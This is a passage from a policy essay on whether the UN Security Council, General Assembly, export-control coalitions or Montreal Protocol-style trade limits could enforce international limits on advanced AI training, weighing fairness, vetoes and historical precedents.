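A mandate that the permanent members would accept might still be unjust to everyone else. If the Council banned training above a certain level after American and Chinese companies had already passed that level, those companies could keep using their best systems while nobody else could lawfully build equally capable ones. The ban would legally protect a lead that would otherwise be temporary. India made a similar complaint about the NPT, which recognises five nuclear powers because they tested weapons before 1967.

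A cap preserves the leading countries' advantage if the Council sets it below the best existing systems. A cap above all existing systems lets other countries catch up over time. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose is of the first kind, because the best existing models used far more computation than it would allow. Their safety argument for a low limit is reasonable, but such a limit strengthens the complaint about fairness.

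The gap between countries in AI was a grievance before anyone proposed a legal remedy. Global Issues' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025) reports that Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the Council that progress in AI was too concentrated among a few companies and countries, and asked for everyone to have a role in building the technology. A year later, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Council that no single nation should dominate AI, according to Yeni Şafak.

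One answer is to offer wider access. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the chemical weapons inspectorate supports peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications to attract members. This would meet the complaint that poor countries miss AI's benefits. It would not give those countries what Choi asked for, because a country that rents access to an American system still depends on the company that built it and on the US government.

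Limits on the AI powers themselves would be a better answer. They could accept the same inspections as everyone else, stop using systems above the cap, or agree to review the cap by a fixed date. Finke recommends a fixed period after which a new organisation would specify the conditions for relaxing the limits. That would at least prevent the AI powers from keeping the ban forever just because it suited them. States would have good reason to doubt a vaguer promise, because the five nuclear powers promised in the NPT to negotiate on disarmament and still have their weapons.

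The permanent members are most likely to reject the terms that would make a mandate fair. But they cannot ignore complaints that a mandate is unfair, because a draft resolution also needs votes from elected members.

### What could change the votes

The most obvious candidate is a mandate that follows a serious AI incident. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its members agreed about who was to blame, and an AI disaster might divide them. In 2020 the Council took more than three months to agree on a resolution about COVID-19, largely because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention the World Health Organization.

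The cause of the incident would probably matter as much as its size. If terrorists used an AI system to make a pathogen, the permanent members would have a common enemy, and the draft on non-state actors would be much easier to pass. If an American company lost control of a system, other governments would demand limits on American companies, and the United States might defend them. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was closer to the second case. The Council met to discuss AI safety two months later but adopted nothing.

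An agreement between the United States and China would change more, because it would remove the second premise of the argument for impossibility. If both had already accepted limits by treaty, a Council resolution would restrict them little further and would extend the limits to their competitors. The Council has worked in this order before. The United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria's chemical weapons before the Council made it binding, and six powers reached the nuclear deal with Iran before the Council endorsed it. The dialogue on AI that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is far from such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

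Fear of third parties could also lead the two to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT during the Cold War partly because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise treats preventing the spread of dangerous AI as an interest that countries share.

At present this fear is probably too weak to affect votes. The United States and China each worry much more about the other than about any smaller country. That could change as training becomes cheaper and more countries become able to develop dangerous capabilities. By then, however, the Council would have to restrain more developers in less time.

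### Snapback and the General Assembly

Since a veto is hard to overcome after a violation, the permanent members could give it up in advance. An AI resolution could copy the snapback clause of the Iran deal, so that sanctions would take effect unless the Council voted to stop them. Such a clause would be hard to adopt, because the United States would not let China trigger sanctions against it with a single vote, and China would not give the United States that power either. They might accept a clause that applied only to other states, but Russia could still veto the original resolution, or obstruct the committee that carried out the sanctions, as it has done with Iran.

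The Uniting for Peace procedure moves a deadlocked question to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly created it in November 1950, in Resolution 377, to escape a deadlock over the Korean War. It applies when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members can refer the matter by a procedural vote, which no permanent member can veto, or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting.

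According to Security Council Report, the Council has referred eight situations this way, most recently Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Assembly has started the procedure itself five times, most recently in 1997. In November 2022 it recommended an international register of the damage in Ukraine, and the Council of Europe created one six months later. Governments that want to act can therefore use an Assembly recommendation as political support.

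A General Assembly recommendation cannot bind a holdout or its suppliers, and Article 103 of the UN Charter does not give it priority over their other treaties. World trade rules contain an exception for measures a government takes to meet its Charter obligations on peace and security. If the Assembly only recommended an embargo on AI chips, governments would have no such obligation. A government that cut off the chips would have to rely on the more disputed exception for its own essential security interests.

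A two-thirds majority would also be hard to reach on AI. The Assembly appointed its scientific panel with only two votes against, but Russia's later text on AI governance won 58 per cent of the votes in committee, not counting abstentions. An embargo would surely be more contentious than either.

Resolution 76/262, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in April 2022, publicizes vetoes by requiring the Assembly's president to call a debate within ten working days of each one, unless an emergency session on the same situation is already meeting. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and the United States, France and the United Kingdom were among its 83 sponsors. A permanent member need not explain its veto at the debate, although every one that has cast a veto since then has spoken.

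The Assembly had held thirteen of these debates by the end of 2025. The first concerned China and Russia's veto of new sanctions on North Korea. Less than two years later, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the existing sanctions. In 2024, permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. The debates may have prevented some vetoes, but they have not been a strong deterrent. A debate over an AI veto would probably embarrass the United States very little, because it already publicly defends its opposition to global controls.

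### Export controls without the Council

A coalition can deny equipment to a holdout without asking the Council. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes that members of an AI agreement withhold chips and chip-making machines from states that refuse to join. A holdout's existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, so its position should weaken over time. The proposal would also bar members' citizens and companies from helping with banned research abroad. Members that complied would gain access to shared computing power.

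The team admits that states outside the coalition could still attract researchers, host projects that members wanted to hide, and sell cheaper AI services because their companies would have no safety rules to follow. Companies in undecided countries might then lobby their governments to stay out too.

A coalition also has to avoid creating another veto. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has been accused of blocking updates to its control lists. A smaller group could decide by majority, or it could leave Russia out, as the governments that now monitor the North Korea sanctions did.

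The plan depends on the United States, China and their close allies all joining. The MIRI team thinks that if they do, an outside country would find it virtually impossible to make the best AI hardware. Export controls could therefore substitute for a mandate that Russia vetoed. They would be a much poorer substitute if the United States or China cast the veto, because the coalition needs those two governments' cooperation most.

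### Trade limits and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters worried that countries outside the treaty would take over the trade in these chemicals. The original text of *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The parties also had to list products containing the chemicals and then ban imports of those products from non-parties. The amended text, also published by UNEP, extends the import ban to more chemicals.

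Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to concentrate advanced AI research in one international body, calls it the first UN treaty that every state ratified. Full membership does not show why countries joined, though supporters of trade limits often treat it as proof that the limits in Article 4 worked.

Article 4's trade limits probably helped bring countries into the treaty, especially exporters, but the evidence does not separate their effect from that of financial aid and substitute chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the import ban had begun. But both had asked for financial help, and in 1990 the parties had agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' costs. Chemical companies were also finding substitutes, which made the treaty cheaper to obey. South Korea, which exported many manufactured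 goods, is the usual example of a country that joined largely because of the trade limits.

Banning imports from non-parties remains a popular idea. *Non party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* recommends that the negotiators of a plastics treaty consider banning imports of plastics and related products from all non-parties. The MIRI team proposes similar bans on importing AI services. The AI bans would be harder to enforce than a ban on CFCs, because a company could hide where it had trained its model.

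Trade limits also work best when outsiders need the members' markets more than the members need what the outsiders sell. That would often be true of a small holdout with a few data centres. If the United States stayed outside, trade limits would require members to give up American AI services, and many would probably leave the agreement instead.
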